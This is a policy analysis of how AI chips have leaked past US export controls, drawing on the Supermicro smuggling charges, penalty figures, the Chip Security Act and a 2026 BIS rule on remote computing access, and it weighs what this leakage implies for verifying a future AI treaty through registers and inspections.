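A treaty register would have made the question much easier to settle. If all 136,000 chips had been on it and 50,000 were actually missing, inspectors who asked to see six at random would have had a 94% chance of picking at least one missing chip. Without one, Commerce took at least five months after opening the case to visit the company, and prosecutors had still announced no charges 17 months after the visit.

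Some of the delay may have been political. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been slow to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Treaty members could also delay accusing a powerful state for fear of endangering other negotiations.

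### The charges over Supermicro servers

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to illegally send $2.5 billion of servers to China. One was Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro, the American company that made the servers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), prosecutors say the defendants used intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. BIS calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever, but these are charges, not court findings.

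Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, but prosecutors also allege that most of the $2.5 billion worth went there. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion in its model. It estimates that the full amount would have bought about 80,000 chips.

Prosecutors allege that one intermediary couldn't have stored or used all the servers it was buying. 80,000 chips would need at least 80 megawatts, even if each used only as much power as an H100. A supplier could have asked where the buyer had that much power and cooling, and an inspector could have gone to check. As with the dies that TSMC made for Huawei, the number sold may have been accurate while the stated customer was false.

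BIS's summary of the charges doesn't describe what the defendants showed to auditors, if anything. Other evidence suggests that substitution is a problem for server inspections. According to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*, five people involved in smuggling Nvidia chips said in December 2024 that they had avoided detection in recent inspections by Supermicro. Some customers had reportedly copied serial numbers onto other servers. These claims came from smugglers and an unnamed person close to the company, but they are one more reason for inspectors to test the chip itself rather than trust a serial number.

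Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to BIS. But Fortune (2026) concluded in May that chips were still flowing to China and Russia.

Fines may not be enough to deter smugglers. In February 2026, Applied Materials received the maximum civil penalty, $252 million, for illegally shipping $126 million of chip-making equipment. If smugglers had a 25% chance of paying a fine of twice the value of their goods, the expected fine would be half that value. Epoch AI lists one broker whose chips resold for about 28% more than the manufacturer's price, and another whose chips resold for about twice that price. The expected fine would exceed the first markup but not the second. The chance of paying is probably below 25%, because a shell company can disappear before anybody collects the fine.

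### The rules in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or monitor them through inventories. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding the Act to the annual defence bill, the last such approval it needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one.

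How much the act would achieve depends on the method Commerce chooses. As drafted, it would allow inspections, statements by companies or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company's statement would do little to stop a smuggler who is willing to lie.

Even the inspections could be weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the March version required only "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for if they were held on a schedule. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, because the broker who rented space in Malaysia could have kept it until the audit. That version also gave Commerce up to a year to introduce the requirement.

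The other new measure is already in force. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could often rent them in another country. Epoch AI describes this as generally permitted and leaves it out of its smuggling estimates. On 16 November, BIS released a rule restricting such rentals, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

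A data center already providing more than this has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must also ask who the data center's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report to BIS.

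BIS's authority to regulate rented computing is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that its rules did not cover such services, and that it supported a bill to give it authority over them. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited the practice since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

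A treaty would need a similar rule, probably with a lower limit. At half their rated speed, 750 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, and Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs of that size. A renter could do this while staying below the American rule's licensing threshold.

### Two readings of the leakage

One reading is that AI chips are hard to track. They are small and valuable, and smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of them despite a powerful government's efforts to stop them. Grunewald and Fist note that someone can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. A state that broke a treaty would have more money than any smuggler and could order its customs officers to help.

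The other reading is that the controls show what happens when nobody keeps accounts, inspectors lack access, and the enforcement agency has little money. This explains much of the leakage. The 2,400 H100s in Malaysia could leave because nobody had to account for them after the first few weeks. The dispute over Megaspeed has lasted so long partly because there is no agreed list of what should be in its buildings. Baker's diversion checks would address both problems. Smuggling on this scale is therefore weak evidence against a treaty with a register and a right to inspect.

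However, the controls may also make hidden chips look easier to find than they would be under a treaty. Much of the evidence about smuggling exists because restricted chips are legal to sell in China. Vendors advertise them online and talk to journalists, and Chinese customs officials record servers containing them as ordinary imports. A government hiding chips from treaty inspectors would stop all of this. Smuggling through commercial middlemen tests how well inspectors could follow declared chips, but it is weak evidence of their chance of finding a secret state data center.

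The leakage would also complicate the start of a treaty. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and 66 times the low end of Baker's range. Sales records would place many of those chips with companies in Southeast Asia, some of which may no longer exist. China could leave the chips out of its first declaration, and inspectors who found them missing from Malaysia would still have to prove where they went.
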